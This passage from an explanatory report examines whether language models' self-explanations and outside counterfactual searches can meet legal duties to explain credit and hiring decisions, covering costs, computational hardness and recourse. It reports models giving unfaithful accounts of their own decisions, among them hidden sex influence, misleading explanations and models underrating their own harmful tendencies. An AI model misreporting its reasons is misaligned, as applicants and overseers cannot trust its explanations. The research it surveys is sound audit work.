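Between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates, while the larger commercial ones were mostly at 6 to 9 per cent. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The victims' sex had changed its decision, although its stated principle implied that sex was irrelevant.

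In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, and no more common than usual when they differed in sex, race or age. This pattern differs from the previous example, which suggests that models mainly misreport the influence of sensitive characteristics. Applicants might be able to change their education or occupation, so errors about these matter for recourse. The gain also varied by subject, from 43 per cent on diabetes to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

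These explanations may improve people's predictions less than they improve language models' predictions. In the experiment, the stronger models' accuracy rose by about 5 points and the weaker models' by 11 or 12. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people explanations that GPT-4 had written for its answers to yes-or-no factual questions. With the explanations, their accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers to altered questions rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could well be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 is an old model, and loan decisions may be easier to predict than answers to trivia questions. But if loan applicants react the same way, the explanations will make them much more confident about what to change without making them much more likely to be right.

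### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | What the model had to do | How the researchers judged it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Change two to four listed inputs | Against the complete decision boundary | Asked for the smallest change, models found it 15% of the time |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Rewrite a text to get a chosen answer | By running the model on the new text | Usually valid for decisions about people, rarely for mathematics |
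| Kalyvas and colleagues | Rewrite a text with a small edit | By running the model and comparing the texts | 12 points more flips per doubling of size |
| Mayne, Kang and colleagues | Explain a decision | By whether other models could predict similar decisions | 11 to 37% of the possible improvement |

These results are compatible because the tasks require different amounts of precision. "Your short time in the job counted against you" helps a reader predict that someone with ten years in the job would do better, but not whether two years would be enough. A model could score well on simulatability gain and still be unable to say where its decision would change. If so, models are better suited to giving the principal reasons that American credit law requires than to giving a threshold such as €40,000.

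Failures are also harder to detect in text than in a table, because nobody can be sure that a smaller edit would have failed to change the model's answer. The film reviews that Kalyvas and colleagues used are easy to flip, since replacing a few words of praise or blame is often enough, but a few adjectives rarely decide a job application. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially, so a law that only required "faithful" explanations would let companies choose the measure that made their explanations look best.

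The evidence on model size fits a similar pattern. Very small models seem to explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest level of ability, extra size helps little. Size helped a lot in the experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues, which included very small models. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the explanations of the Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its skill at locating its decision boundary. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their main table, the larger of two models from the same developer had the higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons.

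Longer reasoning hasn't solved the problem either. The reasoning models were no better than the others at finding the nearest counterfactual, and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length only slightly increased its simulatability gain.

### Asking about one particular change

If an applicant asks about one particular change, such as leaving a career break out of a letter, the model only has to predict whether that edit would change its answer, rather than search for a counterfactual.

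*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether 18 models, including several from 2026, could say what would change their answers. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a mathematics problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. But when the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ, each said no.

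Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake with a programming task. The edit asked for three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", words normally used in loops. The model predicted that its program would still contain no loop, because the request didn't require one, but all five programs it wrote contained a loop. Its prediction was sensible given the instructions but didn't match how it responds to them. A model could make bad predictions about hiring in the same way, by reasoning that a career break shouldn't matter and concluding that it didn't.

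These are individual failures, and on average the models did better than a simple guess. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting "no change", so Zeng and colleagues subtracted the score of such a guess. The remaining score was above zero but limited, and some small and mid-sized models beat several of the most capable ones on this kind of question.

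Models do even worse when asked about their general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. They tested six smaller models and three of the most capable, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship.

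| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

So the models could partly predict how AI systems behave, but could predict almost nothing about how they themselves differ from other systems. When a question concerned harmful behaviour, they also predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One of the nine tests concerned decisions that might depend on a person's race, sex or age, and the correlation for predictions from a description in that test was −0.11. A regulator who asks a hiring model whether it treats women differently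 will therefore learn almost nothing about that model.

This result is bleaker than the one from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, probably because the models in that study were explaining a single decision with the case in front of them. But models can make crude errors even then. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among several short profiles, then name a profile they had ruled out and what it lacked. When the models named a specific missing fact, the profile did contain it about 32 per cent of the time. The equivalent in hiring would be a letter rejecting an applicant for lacking a degree that is listed on their CV.

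When a profile really did lack the fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and ran the model again. In one of three sets of runs, this made the model switch to that profile significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The other two sets showed no clear difference. So even a true complaint about a profile was often not a reliable guide to what would have changed the choice. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones should make fewer errors of this kind.

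### Training models to predict themselves

If models are bad at self-prediction because nobody trains them for it, training might help. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained two small models to state how removing part of the input would change their output, and also found evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

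Zeng and colleagues trained three open models by rewarding correct predictions about their own answers. All three improved, including on questions from sources not used in training. But they were not consistently better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. A correct prediction is useful to a bank whichever model makes it, so the bank has no special reason to ask the model that made the decision.

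Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when another model could use their written reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. In some tests, the question contained a planted hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. Training made it easier to tell from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer, raising accuracy by about 35 points. The improvement was about 2 points for more varied changes to the question. The method also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. Real applications differ in many ways that don't resemble planted hints, so the 2-point improvement is probably the better guide to what such training would do for applicants.

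Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but it also shifted, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports the more hopeful finding that trained self-explanations keep track of changes in behaviour even when the training examples stay the same. A provider could test which happens in its own model by repeating the measurements after training.

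### Whether a self-explanation could satisfy the law

An unchecked self-explanation is a poor way to meet a legal duty. American credit law and the GDPR both require the explanation to be accurate, and a bank that copies a model's reply into a letter has no good evidence that the reply is accurate. Even if only 6 per cent of explanations were misleading, a lender that refused 10,000 people a year would send about 600 misleading letters, and neither the lender nor the applicants could tell which ones they were by reading them.

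GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed on simple questions, which shows that a very capable model can still mispredict its own behaviour. Newer models may be more reliable, since progress elsewhere in AI has been fast, but none of these studies tested the GPT-6 models that employers can already use to screen CVs. A regulator should therefore ask for measurements on the model that the bank uses. Zeng and colleagues regard even trained self-reports as "advisory", and Kalyvas and colleagues want reliability to be "empirically validated rather than assumed".

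A self-explanation is more useful as a candidate to be tested. When the model suggests that three years in the job would have been enough, the bank runs the altered file in a new conversation, several times if the answers vary, before it writes to the applicant. If the suggestion fails, the bank discards it and tries another. The bank also has to try smaller changes, because testing only whether a change alters the decision would let through all of o3's counterfactuals that change far more than necessary.

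The model could even run the altered case itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. The study then gave them a way to send the altered case to a fresh copy of themselves. The answer then comes from an actual run, and the bank can keep a record of that run for anyone who wants to check it.

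## Whether outside testing can find the answer for free text

A bank or regulator that can run a language model can search for a counterfactual without relying on what the model writes about itself. It proposes edits to the application, runs the model several times on each edited version, keeps the edits that raise the approval rate past a set level, and reports the smallest of them. Whether the search succeeds depends mostly on how many edits there are to try.

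### Searching a short list of fields

Suppose an application form has ten fields with five possible values each. Changing one field gives 10 × 4 = 40 new versions, since each field has four other values. There are 45 pairs of fields and 16 ways to change each pair, which adds 720. Running each of the 760 versions 20 times takes 15,200 calls to the model.

With only 20 runs per edit, useless edits can pass by chance. Suppose the model approves the real file 30 per cent of the time, and the bank keeps any edit that gets approval in more than half of its runs. An edit with no effect still has about a 1.7 per cent chance of getting 11 or more approvals out of 20. If all 760 edits were useless, about 13 would pass, and the bank could send the applicant a false explanation. It can prevent this by running those 13 again, 200 times each, and ignoring the earlier results. That takes only 2,600 more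 calls, and a useless edit has practically no chance of passing the second round.

The opposite error, rejecting an edit that works, is harder to notice. An edit that really raises the approval rate to 60 per cent fails the first round about a quarter of the time. If the bank lowers the pass mark for that round to 9 approvals out of 20, it keeps 94 per cent of such edits, but about 86 useless ones also pass, and testing those takes another 17,200 calls.

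To save work, the bank can start with the 40 single-field changes, which take 800 calls. If one of them works, and the bank measures size by the number of fields changed, it can stop there. If none works, it might drop the five fields that seemed to matter least, which leaves 160 two-field changes instead of 720. This pruning is risky because, when an applicant has two problems and either is enough for a refusal, changing one field at a time makes both look irrelevant. The bank then discards the only pair that works. For numerical inputs, *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) offers a more careful way to save queries. Its method uses the results so far to estimate where the decision boundary lies, then tries the points that would reveal most about it.

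### What the search costs

Providers charge by the token for both input and output text. Suppose each call uses 1,000 input tokens, for the instructions and the application, and 200 output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for that model, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives prices of $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Anthropic's model.

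| Search | Calls | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two of ten fields, 20 runs each | 15,200 | $3 | $61 | $243 |
| Every single-word change to a 500-word letter, one run each | 5 million | $1,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The same, 20 runs each | 100 million | $20,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

A lender that refused 10,000 people a year could search all their forms for about $30,000 with Luna or $600,000 with Sol, and for much less if it searched only when somebody asked. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists half-price rates for requests sent in batches. Repeated runs of the same file can also reuse the input at a lower price, which would nearly halve the cost of a call to Sol.

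However, the model may write much more than 200 tokens if it reasons before answering. OpenAI notes that higher reasoning effort can increase the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. With 2,000 tokens of output, searching the form with Sol would cost $334. The bank can't save money by testing at a lower effort than it used for the real decision, because that would test a different decision function.

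### Searching a letter

The table's five million single-word edits come from a letter of 500 words with 10,000 possible substitutes for each. With 20 runs per version, about 86,000 useless edits would pass the first round by chance. There are also more than 12 trillion ways to change two words, and these counts exclude adding a sentence or moving a paragraph.

Most of this effort would be wasted, because a few words rarely outweigh the rest of a long text. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the most important words in a review, then replace them so that the verdict would flip. Replacing three words flipped GPT-4o's verdict on 93 per cent of customer reviews averaging 11 words, but on only 44 to 46 per cent of film reviews averaging 213 words.

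Tan and colleagues, who work at American Express, considered standard methods for ranking words too expensive for language models because they take 100 to 1,000 calls per decision. At the prices above, that is 40 cents to $4 with Sol, which weakens their objection. A bank could also start with whole sentences, as Goethals and colleagues do. Removing each sentence of a 25-sentence letter in turn takes 500 calls and costs $2. The bank can then concentrate on the sentences that made a difference, but it runs the same risk of missing combinations.

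A second language model can narrow the search much further by proposing edits that are likely to work. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a model suggest an edit, tested it on the model they wanted to explain, and sent failed edits back with feedback, such as the explained model's confidence. They stopped at the first success because further edits sometimes undid it. The table shows how often the edits changed the decision when Llama 3.3 70B proposed them. The ranges cover different kinds of feedback and, in the last row, edits to either sentence.

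| Decision to change | One attempt without feedback | Repeated attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 92% | 99–100% |
| The topic of a news article | 42% | 85–98% |
| How two sentences relate | 40–53% | 52–68% |

The model being explained was BERT, a small, older language model, so the rates for a frontier model judging job applications could be quite different. But the savings are large. One proposal and five retries, with 20 test runs each, take 120 calls, which cost 48 cents with Sol. The bank doesn't need to use the deciding model for the proposals, since Mayne and colleagues found that such models rarely identify the smallest change.

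This kind of search can't rule out a smaller, completely different edit, but the bank can at least remove unnecessary parts from the edit it finds. Suppose a successful edit changes five phrases. There are 30 ways to keep some of the changes and undo the others, and testing them all takes 600 calls. If none of these partial versions flips the decision, all five changes are necessary, and the edit passes the test that Fernández-Loría and colleagues proposed.

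### What computational hardness implies

Theoretical results from 2026 suggest that no program, however clever, will remove this limitation. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

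Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy in this sense for a decision tree or an additive rule like our bank's. It is NP-hard for neural networks and for large collections of decision trees, according to the overview *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes the same divide between trees and neural networks for finding the fewest inputs to change. Finding the nearest counterfactual becomes hard even for an additive rule if the changed profile must also be plausible according to a neural network.

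Artelt and colleagues add a proof that approximate answers are hard as well. They use a score proposed by Wachter and colleagues, which combines how far the output is from the wanted one with the size of the change:

score(x′) = loss(f(x′), y′) + λ·d(x, x′)

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial, such as n² or n³. This holds even for neural networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs turn a logic puzzle into a model. For example, a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs might approve a file only if it meets hundreds of conditions such as "input 3 is yes, or input 17 is no, or input 60 is yes". Finding a single approved file solves the puzzle, so even a poor counterfactual can be hard to find.

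Checking an answer can be hard too. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that under some definitions, the time needed to check a proposed explanation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, while under others, checking is about as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. A law that requires the smallest change may be much harder to enforce than one that accepts any change that works.

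These results describe the worst case, and ordinary applications may be easier. Integer programs are also NP-hard in general, but software almost instantly solved the ones that Ustun and colleagues used for recourse. The form with ten fields is small enough to search by brute force. The new proofs also assume yes-or-no inputs and don't deal with language models specifically. Artelt and colleagues stress that hardness doesn't make explanations useless, since approximate searches often produce helpful ones.

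In one respect, outside testers are worse off than the theorems suggest, because they can't look inside the model. If a system approved exactly one of five million versions of a letter, and its rejections contained no information about which one, a tester would need 2.5 million attempts on average, even if P equaled NP. Real models usually give similar files similar results, which is why a search guided by feedback can work.

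So hardness is a good reason not to require a guarantee that an explanation is the nearest one, but a weak reason for refusing to look for any explanation. Artelt and colleagues argue that a reasonably good counterfactual is enough in some applications. Others might need the optimal one, which would make some types of model unsuitable.

### When the smallest edit is meaningless

Even if a bank could run a complete search, it might not find the result useful, because the smallest edit that turns a refusal into an approval could be adding or removing a comma.

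Computer security researchers encounter this problem when they look for adversarial examples, inputs that resemble real ones but make a model give a wrong answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, and scattered dots that made a classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 5. An attacker can find such inputs by minimising the same kind of score that Wachter and colleagues use to find counterfactuals. For several popular methods, *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which the two searches are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their results can be.

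Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally the same, and that counterfactuals explain more only when the changed inputs mean something to people. Freiesleben disagrees. He argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified and only needs to be fairly close to the original, while a counterfactual must be as close as possible and may well be classified correctly. A classifier that never made mistakes would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since some pictures of a 9 look a lot like a given picture of a 3.

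This distinction helps with the comma example. Unless the job is proofreading, the letters with and without the comma describe equally good candidates, so if only one gets an interview, at least one of the decisions is wrong, possibly the original refusal. Knowing that a comma would have led to an interview is useless to the applicant as career advice, but it would be excellent evidence for a complaint.

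A stricter search for the smallest edit can make the explanation worse for someone who wants to understand a decision or change it. Freiesleben argues that there are so many possible images that most of those close to a real one are unlike anything in the training data, so a model's answers there are unreliable. Tables with a few meaningful columns have this problem much less. Letters are probably more like images, since almost every small change produces a text that nobody has written before.

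Freiesleben also describes a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has. The bank probably won't check the claim, and it doesn't change her ability to repay. A bank that searched every possible edit would find many such tricks, and would have good reason not to give them as advice.

### Changing concepts instead of words

A more sensible search edits facts that people would recognise as reasons, such as a candidate's experience or a gap in employment. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) automated this to test whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. A second language model listed the concepts in each question and suggested other plausible values for them. It then rewrote the question, changing or removing one concept and keeping everything else the same. The tested model answered each version 50 times.

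In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. The edit revealed that sex influenced the model's choices, which its explanations never mentioned.

The number of versions is then much smaller. If a letter contains 12 concepts and, for each one, the bank tries removing it and replacing it with two other values, there are 36 versions. Running each version 50 times with Sol costs about $7. Testing all pairs of concepts as well would add about $119.

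Matton and colleagues measure a concept's influence by how far the edits shift the distribution of answers:

effect = average over edits of Σ P(y | edited text) · ln[P(y | edited text) / P(y | original text)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. If an edit raises our applicant's chance of approval from 30 to 60 per cent, the effect is 0.6 · ln 2 + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. An edit that cut the chance from 30 to 5 per cent would score almost the same, 0.20. The measure is good for finding influential concepts, but it doesn't show whether an edit helps or hurts the applicant, so a letter to an applicant should give the approval rates.

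The method pools results from many questions to save calls, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size. This makes sense for auditing a whole recruitment round but is riskier for one person, because pooling pulls an unusual applicant's result towards the average.

The second model also makes mistakes, and some concepts are hard to separate. A rewritten letter that makes someone ten years younger but leaves in thirty years of experience is absurd, and shortening the experience too means changing two things. Someone should read the edited letters before the bank relies on them. Matton and colleagues had to write special instructions for each dataset, and they tested only 30 questions in each of two datasets, on three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

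Whoever writes the list of concepts also decides which explanations the search can find. If an employer leaves out career breaks, even an exhaustive search won't show that someone was denied an interview because of one. Having a language model write the list doesn't solve this, because the employer chooses the model and its instructions. A regulator could set a minimum list for each kind of decision, including protected characteristics, and let applicants add concepts. It could also require companies to register the rest of their list before testing, so that they can't drop a concept after seeing an embarrassing result.

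### What a deployer has to keep

All these tests require the tester to run the same system that made the decision. The deployer has to keep the complete prompt, the settings and a record of the exact model version, and the provider has to keep that version available. The model name in the deployer's log may not identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's default snapshot under the undated name "gpt-6-astra", so a tester with only this name can't prove that a model tested a year later is the same one.

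Anthropic routes many queries about biology and cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. An application from a virologist might trigger this, while the same application with "virology" changed to "history" might not. The decision could then change because a different model made it, so the log has to record which model answered each call. The employer also needs to keep its own copies, because Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days by default, which is too short for most complaints.

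Because identical calls can give different answers, the tester has to rerun both the original file and the edited one, preferably alternating between them so that any change in the provider's service affects both. The deployer can help detect earlier changes by running the original 100 times when it makes the decision. If it recorded 30 approvals then and the tester gets 50 in another 100 runs, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The system has probably changed, so tests on it no longer explain the original decision. If the provider won't keep old versions available, the deployer has to run its tests at the time of the decision.

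Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. Suppose an employer's software looks up a candidate's previous company and finds an article about its bankruptcy. By the time the candidate complains, the article may have changed or disappeared, so the employer needs a copy of what the software retrieved. That copy is enough to test whether different years of experience would change the result with the same article. But if the software looked up the wrong company, correcting the name should also change the article. To test that, the employer needs a copy of the whole collection as it was on the day of the search, or at least of the passages about the right company.

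### Agents that use outside tools

Agents are much harder to rerun. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses other software to do so. A lender's agent might spend hours checking a business register, reading websites, emailing an employer and calculating cash flow. Even with the same file, it may take different steps each time. If it makes 200 choices and has a 99 per cent chance of repeating each one, two runs will match completely only about 13 per cent of the time.

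A log of everything the agent did lets an investigator check its sources and find errors. It can't show what the agent would have done with a different file, because the agent might have asked a question that it never asked in the original run, and the log contains no reply to it. For a rerun to mean anything, the lender would have to keep:

- the version, instructions, settings and stored memory of every model involved, including any helpers that the main agent started
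- every request to an outside tool, with its reply and the time
- copies of the databases and websites the agent could have consulted, or simulated versions that can answer new requests
- every message from a person who intervened, and the rule that turned the agent's findings into a decision

The reruns also have to happen in a closed test environment, or the agent will email the applicant's employer each time. No record can show how the employer would have replied to an email the agent never sent, so the tester has to assume a reply and state the assumption.

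One agent run on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $13 if it used 5 million input tokens, nine-tenths of them at the reduced price for reused text, and 200,000 output tokens. At that price, testing one change chosen by the applicant, with 20 runs of each version, would cost about $516. Searching all 760 changes to a ten-field form would cost nearly $200,000.

A lender can avoid much of this by separating the investigation from the decision. The agent collects its evidence in a file, and a single call to a model, or a simple rule, then decides from that file alone. Anyone with access to the decision step can test it in the usual way, with the evidence held fixed. Such a test doesn't show how the application influenced the investigation. If the agent looks for lawsuits only when an applicant mentions being self-employed, the file will contain the lawsuit but not the reason the agent searched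 for it. To find that reason, the tester still has to rerun the investigation.

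## Whether acting on a true explanation changes the outcome

One of the 420 cases that Arunkumar (2026) constructed for *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* concerns a family refused public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families that have net assets of more than $100,000 or own a home they could live in, and this family is barred on both grounds. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were above the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because it would still own a home.

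Under the housing rules, each problem is enough for a refusal, so the family has to solve them all, whereas the loan applicant needed only one of three changes.

### Advice has to touch every reason

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval. The request has to stay the same, so applying for a different grant doesn't count as recourse for a student who was refused the first one.

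A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the applicant's other facts are. The hitting-set duality, a known mathematical result, implies that an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from some reason, all the facts in that reason stay the same and still guarantee a refusal. If it cites a changeable fact from every reason, the facts that stay the same no longer guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

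Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and no permanent job, and anyone with a low income and no permanent job. An applicant with all three problems is refused for two reasons, but a permanent job would remove both. If the lender instead refuses everyone with a missed payment and everyone with a low income, the two reasons have no fact in common, so an applicant who is told only one and fixes it will still be refused. Our own applicant was refused for a single reason that combines all three inputs, so changing any one of them can reverse the decision.

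Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and servers, and the other three are American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by acting on just one of them. In the seventh, the reasons always shared a fact about the user's role, so acting on any one of them was enough.

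Refusals with several reasons made up 70 per cent of all possible refusals for food assistance and 95 per cent for student aid. These figures count every combination of circumstances equally, however rare. Real applicants probably fail fewer conditions at once, since people who fail several may not apply.

### How well language models explain such refusals

Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote explanations of these refusals. The programs had already made the decisions, and the models were usually given the full rules. Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations in all. The table shows how many were recourse-valid when a refusal had several reasons and the prompt asked only for a short explanation.

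| Models | Range across models | Average with two reasons | Average with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% | 59% | 12% |
| 4 open models, reasoning before they answer | 89–99% | 97% | 76% |
| 5 frontier models | 92–99% | 99% | 84% |

When a refusal had four or more reasons, an applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average, and even frontier models often left something out when using little reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 76 to 93 per cent on these refusals, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 76 to 78 per cent.

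Reasoning helped much more here than it helped models find their own decision boundaries, probably because the rules were in the prompt. When Arunkumar removed the rules, the score of the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. A language model that makes the decisions itself has no complete list of rules, so the results with the rules are probably close to a best case for general-purpose models.

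Asking for a counterfactual didn't help. Prompting three of the smaller models to tell the person exactly what would need to change shifted the share of recourse-valid explanations by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Asking instead for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent, and by up to 5 points for the frontier models. However, most of the small models then also cited more irrelevant facts.

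Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation can meet it without specifying the new value a fact should have. Arunkumar also extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and ran the programs on the altered applications. When the three smaller models had to say exactly what should change, following their advice led to approval only 17 to 21 per cent of the time. Thirteen models also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Depending on the model, 37 to 95 per cent of these were recourse-valid, but the advice worked as written in only 8 to 56 per cent. The 13 models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but not the strongest models.

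Even complete advice can be hard to follow, because meeting one condition may prevent someone from meeting another. If the housing family sells its home, the money from the sale may keep its assets above the limit.

### Checks that miss the failure

A regulator might try to catch bad explanations by checking whether the reasons in them are true. Arunkumar tested several such checks on refusals with more than one reason. The table shows how often each check rated a recourse-valid explanation above one that wasn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

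| Check | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation give a reason that the program recorded? | 49% |
| GPT-6 Luna's rating of whether the reasons are correct | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna's rating of whether acting on the explanation would work | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B's rating of whether acting on it would work | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B's rating of whether acting on it would work | 67% |

The true-reason check does not catch explanations like the housing family's, so an auditor has to ask whether the advice would work. If a model answers that question, the auditor has to know that the model is good enough. Arunkumar could detect the difference between 97 and 67 per cent only by comparing the ratings with exact answers. An auditor who can run the decision system should test the advice on it instead of asking a model.

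These results come from artificial cases and simplified versions of the law, and nobody actually reapplied for anything. A language model identified the facts that each explanation cited. Arunkumar checked 200 of its readings by hand and reached the same verdict on recourse in 95 per cent of them. But Arunkumar was both the author and the only annotator, so the check is weak protection against mistakes that Arunkumar and the model share. The main mathematical point doesn't depend on the experiments.

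### Principal reasons that lead nowhere

The housing family's explanation gives what most people would call a principal reason. American credit law would require a lender to give the second ground too if it was also a principal reason. However, the official advice is to list no more than four reasons. As Arunkumar points out, a lender could follow that advice and still give no recourse to an applicant with five independent problems.

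Lenders that use scores instead of fixed thresholds have a similar problem. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) used three public credit datasets to test the common practice of listing the four inputs with the largest weights according to SHAP or LIME, a similar method. On the dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, a simple additive model refused 56 per cent of people. Of these, 41 per cent could have got approval by changing one input, 37 per cent would have had to change several, and 22 per cent could not have got approval whatever they changed. Yet 77 per cent of the SHAP lists and 93 per cent of the LIME lists contained no input that could change the decision by itself.

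Some of those lists may still have helped, because changing an input can achieve nothing alone but work in combination with other changes. But a list doesn't show which inputs people have to change together. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, only reduced the failure rate for SHAP from 77 to 70 per cent.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to an input that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two thirds. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age scores 0.

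Naming the factor behind a denial still doesn't tell the applicant how far or in which direction to change it. In one test, a person using 99 per cent of their available credit would have been approved at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could have got the loan by earning at least $581 less, but not by earning more. That person's letter could truthfully have given "income" as the reason, but almost anyone would have taken this to mean that their income was too low. A counterfactual that gave the amount and direction would have been strange but correct.

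For people who can't change the outcome, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. Telling the regulator is a good idea, but withholding the reasons would defeat other purposes of the law. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), American legislators wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. An applicant refused because of age can't change the outcome, but has an especially strong interest in knowing the reason.

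### Experiments with people

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals help people succeed when they reapply. About 100 participants in each experiment advised fictional students whom an employer had rejected for internships. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills, and a course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. They saw one or two examples of ratings that would have succeeded, or a ranked list of the three most important skills.

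| | One counterfactual | Ranked list | Two counterfactuals | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
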